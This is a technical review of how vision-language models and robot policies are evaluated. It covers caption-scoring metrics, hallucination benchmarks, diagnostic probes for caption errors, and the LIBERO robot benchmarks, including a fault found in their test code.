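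"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it was then asked to classify examples of it, write new ones and edit existing ones. The potemkin rate, which measures how often models failed at these tasks despite giving a correct definition, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. For classification, 0 means no errors and 1 means the model did no better than guessing, so a rate of 0.55 means about 27% of its yes-or-no answers were wrong. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

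How much these results show about models' grasp of concepts is open to dispute. A correct definition may not prove understanding even in people, since plenty of students can recite what confirmation bias is and then misidentify it. Some of the errors could also come from a missing skill. Rhyme depends on sound, but a language model processes pieces of words whose spelling indicates pronunciation only indirectly. Literary devices also have disputed cases, where an answer marked wrong may be defensible. These objections affect the size of the rates more than the practical lesson, which is that a correct definition can't replace a test on examples. The study used only text and models that are now old, so its rates can't be applied to concepts in pictures.

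Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, found a related mismatch with photographs. They asked eight open vision-language models questions such as what a strong wind would do to the umbrellas on a beach. In one condition the models simply answered. In the other they first had to write the causes as a chain, for example "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". With T as the average score for plain answers and C as the average for chains, both out of 10, the gap is

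(T − C) / T

A model that scores 7 for answers and 2 for chains has a gap of 0.71. Seven of the eight models had gaps above 0.5, scoring 6 to 8 for answers and below 2.5 for chains. Fine-tuning on 45,000 examples with chains did not close the gap for most models, though one model had almost no gap before fine-tuning.

Hoang and Hasan interpret low chain scores as a sign that models answer fluently without structural understanding. But many of the failed chains were blank or malformed, so the low scores seem to reflect, at least partly, trouble with an unfamiliar output format. In earlier work that they cite, models scored up to 68% when they only had to choose a valid chain from a list. Testing the format on questions with obvious chains would help separate the two explanations.

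### Forty items for "inside"

The following plan tests whether a vision-language model has learned the relation "inside". It has 40 items in four groups of ten. Each item is a pair of pictures showing the same two things, and the question is always whether one thing is inside the other.

| Group | Example where the answer is "yes" | Example where the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A ball in an open box | The ball beside the box |
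| Odd | A sheep in a roofless pen | The sheep just outside the fence |
| Lookalike | A spoon in a glass jar | The spoon behind the jar, visible through the glass |
| Single cue | A dot within a winding closed line | The dot outside the line, in one of its bays |

The model passes an item only if it gets both pictures right, as in the pair scoring described earlier. A model that guesses would pass a quarter of the items on average, and six or more of the ten items in a group only about 2% of the time.

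To measure consistency, the tester makes five versions of each item that differ only in details that shouldn't matter, such as the ball, the background or the camera angle. The report should give the average pass rate over all versions, the share of items passed in all five, and the lowest of the four group scores. A large difference between the first two figures means that success depends on those details, as it often did for Qwen3.5-27B.

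Suppose three models get these scores on the first version of the test:

| | Typical | Odd | Lookalike | Single cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 36 |
| Model B | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 28 |
| Model C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 28 |

Model A's profile is what a tester would expect from a model that has the concept, at least for still pictures. Models B and C have the same total but probably different problems.

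Model B seems to treat "surrounded in the picture" as "inside". That rule works for the ball and the sheep and is correct for flat drawings, which would explain the good score on single cues. It fails for the spoon behind the jar, where the answer depends on depth. More items with glass, mirrors and objects in front of open boxes would test this explanation.

Model C may depend on details of real containers, such as a rim that hides part of the ball, or it may be bad at following thin lines. The tester can give it the same drawings as grids of digits. If it succeeds with the digits, the fault is more likely in its image processing than in its grasp of the concept, as with some of o3's failures on ConceptARC. If it fails with the digits too, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to trace a winding line in either form.

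Testers should also ask each model to define "inside" in a separate conversation. If model B's definition correctly requires the spoon to be within the space the jar encloses, but the model still fails nine of the ten lookalikes, its definition did not predict how it used the word.

Ten items per group are only enough to detect large differences. A score of 8 out of 10 is consistent with a true pass rate from about 44% to 97%, so model A's 8 on single cues is not reliably worse than its 10 on typical items. The drop from 8 to 1 between model C's last two groups is too large to be chance. A tester would need about 200 items per group to distinguish an 80% pass rate from a 90% one with reasonable confidence.

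## Scoring captions and tracing their errors

Many different captions can correctly describe the same photograph, whereas a question such as whether a spoon is inside a jar has one right answer. Researchers have changed their scoring methods as captions have grown from about ten words to several hundred, but they still use some older measures that can rank a vague caption above a better one.

### Comparing a caption with human captions

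For years the usual method was to collect several human captions for each image and measure how closely the model's caption matched them. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, introduced the best-known measure of this kind. CIDEr counts the single words and short runs of words in each caption and compares the counts. The core of the formula, as *Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing* (2025) gives it, is

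score = (1/m) · Σⱼ [g(c) · g(sⱼ)] / [‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖]

Here c is the model's caption, s₁ to sₘ are the m human captions, and g lists how often each run of words occurs. The fraction is 1 when two captions use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no words. The full measure also gives rare words more weight than common ones.

Suppose five people caption the photograph of a cow on a beach. All five use the words "cow" and "beach", and each adds one word that nobody else uses, such as "brown" or "sunny". If we count single words only, weight them equally and ignore words such as "a" and "on", three possible captions score as follows:

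| Caption | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "A cow on a beach" | 2/√(2 × 3) | 0.82 |
| "A cow on a beach with an umbrella" (false) | 2/√(3 × 3) | 0.67 |
| "A cow on a beach with a yellow ear tag" (true) | 2/√(5 × 3) | 0.52 |

The vague caption scores highest, and the false mention of an umbrella lowers the score less than the correct mention of an ear tag. None of the five people mentioned the tag, so "yellow", "ear" and "tag" count as three mismatches. Giving rare words extra weight can increase the penalty, because "tag" is rarer than "cow", though it would help the caption if one of the five people had also mentioned the tag.

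Vedantam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between CIDEr and people's judgements of a few captioning methods. People judged which methods came closest to the consensus of the human captions, which CIDEr is also meant to measure. The correlation is therefore much better evidence that CIDEr measures consensus than that it detects false statements or favours useful detail.

Word matching works even less well on long captions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports opposite results for Qwen3.5-4B from two measures of precision, the share of a caption's content that is correct. One measure counted how many of the caption's content words also appeared in three reference captions, and ranked Qwen3.5-4B last of 14 models, with a precision of 0.313. The other used a language model to split the caption into separate claims and check each against the references, and ranked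 Qwen3.5-4B first, with 0.879. Qwen3.5-4B's captions ran to about 5,200 characters and began with remarks about what the user wanted, so many of their words could not match a reference even when the description was right.

### Counting false and missing objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure called CHAIR that counts false objects directly. It has two versions:

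- CHAIR per object = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions.

The researchers combined MS-COCO's object labels with its human captions to decide which objects were in each image. Using either source alone gave hallucination rates that were too high, presumably because each omits some objects.

Suppose a photograph shows five objects: a cow, a dog, a boat, a fence and a bucket. Caption A is "A cow and a dog stand between a boat and a fence while a man watches". There is no man. Caption B is "A cow outdoors".

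| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 5 | 1 |
| Hallucinated objects | 1 | 0 |
| CHAIR per object | 1/5 = 20% | 0/1 = 0% |
| At least one hallucination | Yes | No |
| Recall (true objects mentioned) | 4/5 = 80% | 1/5 = 20% |

For the two captions together, CHAIR per caption is 1/2, or 50%, and CHAIR per object is 1/6, or about 17%.

Caption B scores better on both versions of CHAIR, and a developer could improve a model's score by training it to say less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports recall alongside CHAIR, to show whether a drop in hallucinations came with missing content. The caption "An outdoor scene" mentions no objects, so its CHAIR per object is 0/0, and only its recall of zero shows that it misses the objects in the image.

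It is best to report the two figures separately, because wrongly mentioning a man in a caption matters a great deal to someone searching an archive for pictures of people but hardly at all to a farmer looking for a cow.

CHAIR per caption also rises with length, even if the error rate per object stays the same. If each object mentioned has an independent 5% chance of being absent from the image, a caption with four objects has a 19% chance of containing a hallucination (1 − 0.95⁴), and one with 20 objects has a 64% chance. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same length limit. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses a common protocol, with 500 random MS-COCO images and at most 140 tokens per caption.

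Even with recall added, CHAIR covers only objects on a fixed list. It would miss a wrong colour, a wrong count, or a cow described as chasing the dog when the dog is chasing the cow.

### nocaps and POPE

*nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) tested whether captioning models could describe objects that their training captions had not covered. The test has 166,100 human captions for 15,100 images, with more than 500 classes of object. Of these classes, 394 were rare or absent in the training captions, compared with eight in the previous test of this kind. The paper's best models outperformed direct transfer from MS-COCO but scored well below the human baseline.

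Better object detectors improved the results, so an object could be new to a system's captioner even though its detector had already learned to recognise it. The test is also much less useful for showing zero-shot ability today, because web-trained models have probably seen captions for most of the 394 classes.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, argued that CHAIR was too sensitive to the wording of the request and biased towards short captions. Their alternative, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes the three ways of choosing the absent ones:

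- at random from the MS-COCO list
- from the objects that are most common in the dataset
- from objects that usually accompany something in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

The last group tests for the scene shortcut, so a tester should report it separately. The share of "yes" answers also matters, because a model that always answers "yes" can get an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, that looks respectable. Such a model gets 50% of the questions right, with 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 score of 67%.

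POPE only partly avoids the difficulty of interpreting free text. A tester can search the model's reply for "yes" or compare the probabilities of particular tokens, in which case they must also choose which tokens to count. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* distinguishes four such methods and could not verify which one any of the published baselines it surveyed had used. Small differences between POPE scores from different papers may therefore mean little.

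POPE also doesn't test captions. A model may correctly answer that there are no skis in an image and still mention skis in a long description. The questions also don't measure which objects the description would leave out.

### Benchmarks for detailed captions

The newer benchmarks use a language model as a judge to check captions against long lists of facts. In most of them, the judge receives the caption but not the image.

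In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, including photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. They asked each model the questions with the image present, then had a separate language model answer them from the first model's caption alone. GPT-5 answered close to 98% correctly from the images, and accuracy was about nine percentage points lower when the separate model used GPT-5's captions. Accuracy fell by 9.2 to 16.4 points for the leading commercial models and by up to 32.4 points for open ones.

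This comparison distinguishes weak vision from weak description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, scored only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the judge had only their captions. The small model could evidently recognise many things that it left out of its captions.

The overall CaptionQA scores need some care because a caption earns points even when the judge marks the answer as missing from it. The caption receives 1/K + 0.05 points, where K is the number of options, so with four options a caption that answers none of the questions would score 0.30. Yang and colleagues chose this rule so that leaving out information would lower a model's score less than misleading the reader.

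Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, used more questions per image, about 74 on average, and reported omissions separately. If the judge answers a share of the questions (coverage) and gets a share of those right (accuracy when answered), then

share of all questions right = coverage × accuracy when answered

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this is 73.7% × 93.3% = 68.7%. Of every 100 questions, the judge answered about 69 correctly and 5 wrongly, and found no answer to 26. For GPT-5.5, it answered about 47 correctly and 3 wrongly, and found no answer to 49. When the judge answered, it was right 93% to 94% of the time for all 13 models, so the models differed almost entirely in how much their captions left out. Captions were weakest on counts, camera angles and attributes such as colour and texture.

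*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) splits long human captions of 300 images into 14,965 facts. A judge marks each fact as correctly described, wrongly described or not mentioned in the caption being scored. Coverage is the share of facts that the caption mentions, rightly or wrongly, and precision is the share of mentioned facts that it describes correctly.

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the strictest of these scores in *PerceptionRubrics*. Each of their 1,038 images has about four essential facts and six details that models often get wrong. A caption that fails on any essential fact scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the other details it gets right. They score captions this way because a single wrong digit can make the description of a financial table useless, and an average over many facts would hide the error.

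These are some of the results, in per cent:

| | Coverage (Huang and colleagues) | Accuracy when answered (Huang and colleagues) | Coverage (Liu and colleagues) | Precision (Liu and colleagues) | Strict score (Wei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7 | 93.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5 | 93.9 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3 | 93.4 | – | – | – |
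| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.3 | 93.3 | – | – | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.4 | 93.0 | 68.5 | 86.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 94.5 | – | – | 12.6 |

Leading models of mid-2026 thus still left out between a fifth and a half of the facts on these lists. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best systems at the end of 2026 probably leave out fewer.

The rate of false statements is less certain. Huang and colleagues counted about 7% of answered questions as errors, while Liu and colleagues counted 14% to 21% of mentioned facts as errors for the models they tested that appear in the table. The wording of the checklist may explain part of the difference. Many of its items are questions about whether the caption describes something, such as a low fence with coloured panels. If the caption omits the fence, a judge could reasonably choose either "no" or "not mentioned", but "no" counts as an error.

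Both methods also miss some hallucinations. If a caption mentions a man on the beach who isn't in the image, and no item on the list concerns a man, the score doesn't drop. To catch such errors, a tester has to check every claim in the caption. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) measures both precision and recall. For precision, a judge splits the caption into separate claims and checks each against the image and a reference description. For recall, the judge answers questions using only the caption. For one test item, the judge could answer the same 20 of 23 questions from each of three methods' captions, but the captions differed greatly in length and precision.

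The strict score has the opposite weakness of making a fairly accurate model look very poor in some cases. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each of four essential facts right, it will get all four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). GPT-4o's score of 12.6% therefore doesn't mean that seven-eighths of its statements were false.

Omissions are also the main fault in video captions. According to the *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions supported the right answer to 42.6% of about 8,000 questions, omitted the answer to 53.9%, and were wrong on the remaining 3.5%.

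### Checking the judge

A caption's score depends on which model judges it. Huang and colleagues had three language models answer questions from the same Gemini 3.1 Pro captions. Qwen3-8B answered 43.3% correctly, Qwen3-32B 68.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 78.2%. Some judges guess when a caption doesn't contain the answer, and guesses are sometimes right. The three best captioning models still ranked in the same order with every judge, so comparisons under one judge are much safer than absolute scores.

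Yang and colleagues tested whether their judge was guessing by giving it no caption. In 92.6% of cases, it correctly replied that it could not answer. This check is the caption equivalent of a blind baseline, and any tester can run it in a few minutes.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of detailed captions in *CapArena*, then compared those choices with automatic scores. Vision-language models used as judges agreed with people better than older measures did. Judging by the human choices, leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, wrote captions at least as well as people did.

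That is surprising for a model that came last or nearly last on two of the newer benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues used mostly everyday scenes, while Wei and colleagues chose crowded pictures, documents and app screens. The evaluations also measure different things, since a person comparing two captions may prefer the clearer one without noticing that both omit twenty facts.

Wei and colleagues compared their scores with Vision Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers about images. The five models that appeared in both came out in the same order, which is unlikely to happen by chance (1 in 120). But the five differ widely in ability, and the preferences cover many kinds of request besides captions. A second judge, GPT-5.5, gave scores about six points higher than the usual judge but ranked three test models in the same order.

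The people and models that write the reference facts can also introduce bias. Huang and colleagues based their questions on descriptions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first in their results. They acknowledge that the questions may favour its way of describing things. Wei and colleagues kept only images for which three models agreed on the reference caption, which may have removed some of the images that were hardest for those models.

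None of this replaces comparing the judge with people on the tester's own captions. A practical minimum is to have two people label a hundred claims as true or false without seeing the judge's decisions, then report how often the judge agrees with them, separately for each label. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) provides captions with different types of labelled errors, so testers can also see which types a judge tends to miss.

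### Five tests for a bad caption

Once a tester knows that a caption is wrong or shallow, the next step is to find out why. Suppose a model describes the photograph of the cow as "A quiet beach with gentle waves". These tests can narrow down the cause:

1. Ask about the missed detail directly, in a new conversation. If the model confirms that there is an animal in the picture and names it, it can detect the cow but left it out. Ask about an absent animal too, in case the model tends to answer "yes".
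2. Crop the image to the cow and enlarge it. If the model now recognises the cow, the animal was probably too small in the original, or the beach misled the model. To separate these explanations, cover the beach with plain grey and leave the cow at its original size.
3. Replace the image with a perfect written description and request the same caption. If the new caption still omits the cow, the model is choosing badly what to mention, and better vision would not help.
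4. Change the request for detail. Ask for a full description, then for one written for a farmer who has lost an animal. If the cow appears, the original request was at least partly to blame.
5. Read the image encoder's features with a simple classifier. The encoder is the part of the model that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. If a classifier can detect cows from those numbers, the information was available at that point.

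The same tests work for false details. Gato added a batter to a picture that showed only a pitcher. If a model does this but answers "no" when asked whether there is a batter, the mistake probably arose while the model was writing the caption. If it answers "yes", the next test is the crop.

The classifier test, usually called a linear probe, needs more preparation. The tester collects several hundred pictures with cows and as many without, runs them through the encoder and records its output x for each. Training then finds weights w and a constant b for

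p(cow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

The classifier is kept simple so that it can't do much visual processing of its own. The tester measures its accuracy on held-out pictures. If the set contains an original and an edited version of the same picture, both must go into the training data or both into the held-out data, as in the protocol of *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026). Otherwise the classifier may succeed by recognising a picture it saw in training.

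The classifier also needs a baseline. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) shuffles the labels 1,000 times and uses the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a reference level. It warns that a score near this level doesn't prove the information is absent. The classifiers read an average over all patches of the image, which can hide small objects. If a cow covers 6 of 576 patches, its signal is averaged with that of 570 patches of sand and sea.

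A successful result also shows only that a classifier trained for the purpose can extract the information. The language model itself may never have learned to do so. This test also requires access to the model's internals, so testers have to rely on the other four tests for closed commercial models.

### Pictures that the encoder confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) provides the clearest evidence of faults in the encoder. Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of visibly different images that CLIP, then the usual encoder in open vision-language models, represented almost identically. They used the image-only encoder DINOv2 to check that the images differed, and selected pairs with a similarity above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2, where 1 means the same representation.

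The MMVP benchmark consists of 150 of these pairs, with 300 simple questions such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model must answer both questions in a pair correctly to score, so guessing gives 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below chance, and even GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine types, including direction, counting and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are both built on CLIP, tended to fail on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Nine types are not many, though, and some may be difficult for any system. A training experiment provides better evidence that CLIP contributes to the errors. When the researchers replaced some of the CLIP features in LLaVA with DINOv2 features, its MMVP score rose. Above a DINOv2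 share of about 75%, the benefit shrank and the model became much worse at following instructions.

The benchmark shows that encoders can cause errors and that a fluent language model can't reliably compensate for them. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary captions, because the researchers chose pairs that CLIP confuses.

Newer models have reduced this problem. Tong and colleagues ran a related test on encoders alone, in which OpenAI's original CLIP models matched about 20% of pairs to their descriptions and the newer SigLIP models matched 37% to 38%. Liu and colleagues later trained ten versions each of an older design (CLIP with the language model Vicuna-7B) and a newer one (SigLIP with Qwen3-4B). Average MMVP scores rose from 54 to 76 out of 100, while average POPE scores barely changed, from 86 to 88. The new language model may have contributed to the MMVP gain, and the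 scores aren't comparable with the original pair scores because Liu and colleagues rescaled their benchmarks. Getting better at telling similar pictures apart evidently doesn't remove object hallucinations by itself.

Some recent models have no separate encoder at all and process image patches in the same network as the text. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares the two designs by measuring how much a model's text prediction worsens without the real image:

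visual information gain = loss with a uniform image − loss with the real image

Part of this gain remains when the patches of the image are shuffled, since overall colours and textures are still there. The rest depends on layout, or where things are in the image. Models acquired colour and texture information within a billion tokens of training, but layout information started near zero and grew slowly. The advantage of a separate encoder was almost entirely in layout, above all in reading text within images. Large encoder-free models such as Gemma 4 12B do learn layout, so leaving out the encoder doesn't rule out good descriptions. This slow growth may help explain why a weakly trained model can name the type of scene but misplace the objects in it, though the experiments measured prediction loss and didn't score captions.

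### Visual information that the language model doesn't use

In other cases the encoder represents the detail and the model still gets it wrong. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers trained to read the coordinates of each object from different layers of three models. They were 100% accurate on the encoder's layers but less accurate on the language model's layers in all three models. In Llama 3.2, accuracy rose gradually through the language model's layers, with a jump after the first layer that draws on the image, but never reached the encoder's level.

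This suggests that some information is lost or becomes harder to read as it passes from the encoder to the language model. But the pictures were charts, in which objects are clear and separate, so perfect accuracy on them doesn't mean that an encoder would represent a cow half-hidden behind a boat equally well.

Visual information can also fade within the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that, on tasks that require separating objects from their background, visual information increased through the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped steeply. The late drop may be normal, since the final layers have to prepare the next word. But the same study found that some of the visual information in the language model made its perception worse, which is harder to explain that way.

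A tester can find where a detail disappears by training separate classifiers on the encoder, on the language model's processing of the image, and on its processing of the question. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses this method for diagrams. It could show whether a model never passes on the direction of an arrow, or passes it on but fails to connect it with the question.

There isn't good evidence that newer models have solved this problem. The 2025 studies used open models that are now old, and nobody outside the companies can run the same classifiers on closed models. The CaptionQA results show a related but different failure, in which a model leaves information out of its caption even though it used that information to answer a question about the image correctly.

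### Expectations from text

A language model's knowledge from text can outweigh the picture, as it apparently did with the five-legged dogs. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports the same problem with classic visual illusions. When the researchers changed a picture so that the right answer changed too, many models repeated their original answer. Their high accuracy on the standard versions apparently came partly from familiarity with the illusions.

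Captioning models can also make errors because they build on their own earlier words. After "a pitcher throws the ball", the word "batter" is likely even if the picture doesn't show one. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) found that hallucinations generally increased with the length of the output. Some of that increase would occur without this effect, because longer captions make more claims.

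The experiments in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) suggest that length alone doesn't explain the hallucinations. Changing the image or the text that the model had to continue made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. The researchers attribute this to the model's reliance on context, especially its own previous words, and to pressure to make the description seem complete and coherent.

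A simple test for this is to give the model the beginning of its own caption without the image. If it adds the same batter, the text alone was enough to produce the error, though it may not have caused the error in the original caption. A batter that appears only when the image is included suggests a visual mistake.

Training can weaken the effect. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* trained a version of LLaVA-NeXT to prefer answers consistent with its own short replies, and this version hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than the original did at 40%. Recent commercial models also seem to handle length better. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 561 tokens per image and GPT-5.5 wrote 222, but the judge's accuracy when it answered was almost the same for both. Wei and colleagues found no significant correlation between the length of Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions and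 its scores. These findings give some reason for optimism about long captions, but neither test checks every invented detail, and the illusion results show that expectations still mislead models when a familiar picture changes.

### Short training captions and short requests

A model trained on captions such as "a man on a horse" learns to write similar ones. This could plausibly explain shallow captions, but the direct evidence is limited.

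In the most relevant experiment, Liu and colleagues had ten models caption the same 1.2 million images and used each set of captions to train otherwise identical vision-language models. Captions with higher coverage tended to produce models that did better on tests of image understanding. After controlling for precision, a ten-point increase in coverage was associated with a gain of 1.2 points on these tests in one design and 2.2 in the other. Precision had no clear effect on these scores. It seemed to matter more for hallucination tests, but that result was not statistically significant.

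These estimates are uncertain because they come from only ten captioning models. The experiment also varied what the captions covered, not length itself, and measured how accurately models answered questions. It therefore supports the idea that sparse captions teach a model less about images, but it doesn't directly show that they make the model's own captions shallow.

For recent models, the request probably matters more than the training captions. Yang and colleagues asked models for a very short caption, a detailed description and a very long one, which averaged 21, 317 and 471 words. Scores rose by an average of 33.8 points from the short caption to the detailed one, but by only another 0.35 from the detailed one to the very long one. The short captions evidently left out much of what the models could describe, so a tester who asks for "a caption" and gets a vague sentence learns little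 about the model's vision.

When the prompt listed the categories of information to cover, scores were lower than for the very long captions in 23 of 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average. Models often copied the list's structure and filled it in with brief phrases. A plain request for detail is therefore better than a long checklist for testing whether the request caused an omission.

Yang and colleagues also suggested causes for the errors based on how much longer captions helped. Asking for detail raised scores on document structure and shopping-page text by 41 to 56 points, which they took to mean that the models had the information but had left it out. Scores on robot scenes rose by only 6 to 34 points, which they attributed to missing visual information. Their own results make the second conclusion doubtful, because robot scenes had the largest gap between scores from the image and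 scores from the caption, at 13.8 points for GPT-5 and 29.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models could answer many of these questions when asked about the image directly, so at least part of the problem was that a general request for detail didn't tell them which details a robot would need.

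## Testing whether a robot policy follows the instruction

A robot's smooth reach for an object looks much the same whether its policy worked out what the instruction required or repeated a movement from training. The success rate doesn't distinguish between the two if the test includes only familiar tasks. Suppose a policy has learned from 50 demonstrations to put a bowl on a stove, always in the same simulated kitchen. If the test repeats that task in the same kitchen, a policy that makes the same movement every time will score close to 100%.

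### Why LIBERO scores are so high

Most developers of vision-language-action models report results on LIBERO, usually on four suites of ten tasks each. Every instruction in the Spatial suite concerns a black bowl, which the policy has to find from a description of its location. In the Object suite, the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, and the Long tasks have several steps.

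Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, background, objects and rule for success as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. They therefore built a version with larger changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. They used it to test OpenVLA, an open model, and π0 and π0.5, both from the company Physical Intelligence.

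Some of these changes, especially moving objects or changing the task, cut scores from above 90% to zero or close to it. On Goal with new positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. When the researchers moved the target object gradually, success rates fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5.

In one run, a policy told to put the salad dressing in the basket picked up a can of alphabet soup that had replaced it. With nothing in the dressing's place, the arm closed its gripper on air. Given the nonsense instruction "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm moved almost as it did with the real instruction. One policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

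Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised action sequences and layouts. The runs with absent objects support this well, though they are illustrations without trial counts. The nonsense instruction is weaker evidence because no action would be correct. In most LIBERO suites, the scene alone identifies the task the policy was trained on, so performing that task is a reasonable guess.

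Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *LIBERO-Plus*. They first gave policies a blank instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, did about as well on the Object suite as it had with the original instruction. This is like a blind baseline, but with the words withheld instead of the image. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, and success fell almost to zero. When asked for the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

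They inferred from this that the models tend to ignore language completely, but their figures don't quite fit that conclusion. When they reworded the instructions without changing the task, the original OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, which could hardly happen if the words had no effect.

### A fault in the test code

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the released LIBERO-PRO code also had a fault. The code read the instruction from the task file's name, but the edited instruction was inside the file. The policy therefore received the original wording both in the tests with paraphrases and in those with changed tasks.

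Under those conditions, even a policy that follows instructions perfectly would fail a changed task, because it would carry out the original task while the software checked for the new one. A good score on paraphrases also wouldn't show that the policy can handle them, since it never received them. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. The fault doesn't affect the position tests, which don't change the instruction.

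With the correct instructions, π0.5 completed 11% to 53% of changed tasks, depending on the suite. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that reads the object's name from the instruction and is given the positions of everything in the scene. It succeeded in 90 of 100 runs on the changed Object tasks, so the tasks were feasible and π0.5's 11% reflects a failure of the policy.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) may have reused the faulty scores in *APT*. They propose an initial training stage, without language, for the part of the model that generates movements, and report an average of 27% on LIBERO-PRO against 11% for π0.5. They list π0.5 at 0% or 1% on changed tasks in every suite, and at exactly 38% on Goal with new positions. These look like scores from the original evaluation. If they are, the comparison exaggerates the method's advantage on changed tasks.

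### Nuisance and counterfactual changes

Chen and colleagues argue that a test must separate changes that leave the right action the same from changes that call for a different one. They call these nuisance and counterfactual changes. Let s be the scene and ℓ the instruction, with s′ and ℓ′ for the versions after the change. Two indicators describe what happens:

Δk = 1 if k(ℓ′) ≠ k(ℓ), otherwise 0

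Δa = 1 if a\*(s′, ℓ′) ≠ a\*(s, ℓ), otherwise 0

Here a\*(s, ℓ) is the action the task requires, meaning the right object, goal and locations, ignoring small differences in the path. The term k(ℓ) is the training instruction most similar to ℓ. One hypothesis is that the policy works like a lookup table and repeats the movement for k(ℓ).

| Change | Example | Δk | Δa | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Place" instead of "put" | 0 | 0 | Nuisance |
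| New appearance | The bowl in another colour | 0 | 0 | Nuisance |
| Swapped positions | Soup and dressing trade places | 0 | 1 | Counterfactual |
| Changed task | The plate instead of the bowl | 0 or 1 | 1 | Counterfactual |

Only Δa decides the type. A lookup policy would pass every nuisance test, since the old movement still works, and fail the counterfactual ones. These are π0.5's success rates with correct instructions, in per cent, from 500 runs each:

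| Suite | Familiar task | Paraphrase | New appearance | Swapped positions | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

In every suite, both nuisance scores are higher than both counterfactual scores. Averaging the four Object scores into a single robustness score would give about 56%, which is not representative of any of them. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 showed the same pattern, scoring at most 2.2% on swapped positions.

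### What the robot did instead

A low success rate doesn't reveal what went wrong, so Chen and colleagues ran 381 targeted probes of π0.5 and had a person label what the robot did in each:

| Behaviour | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 200 | 52.5% |
| Another task from training | 59 | 15.5% |
| Mixture of familiar movements | 5 | 1.3% |
| Requested task, exactly or nearly | 101 | 26.5% |
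| No coherent movement | 16 | 4.2% |

The robot followed familiar behaviour in 69% of the runs and moved incoherently in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar.

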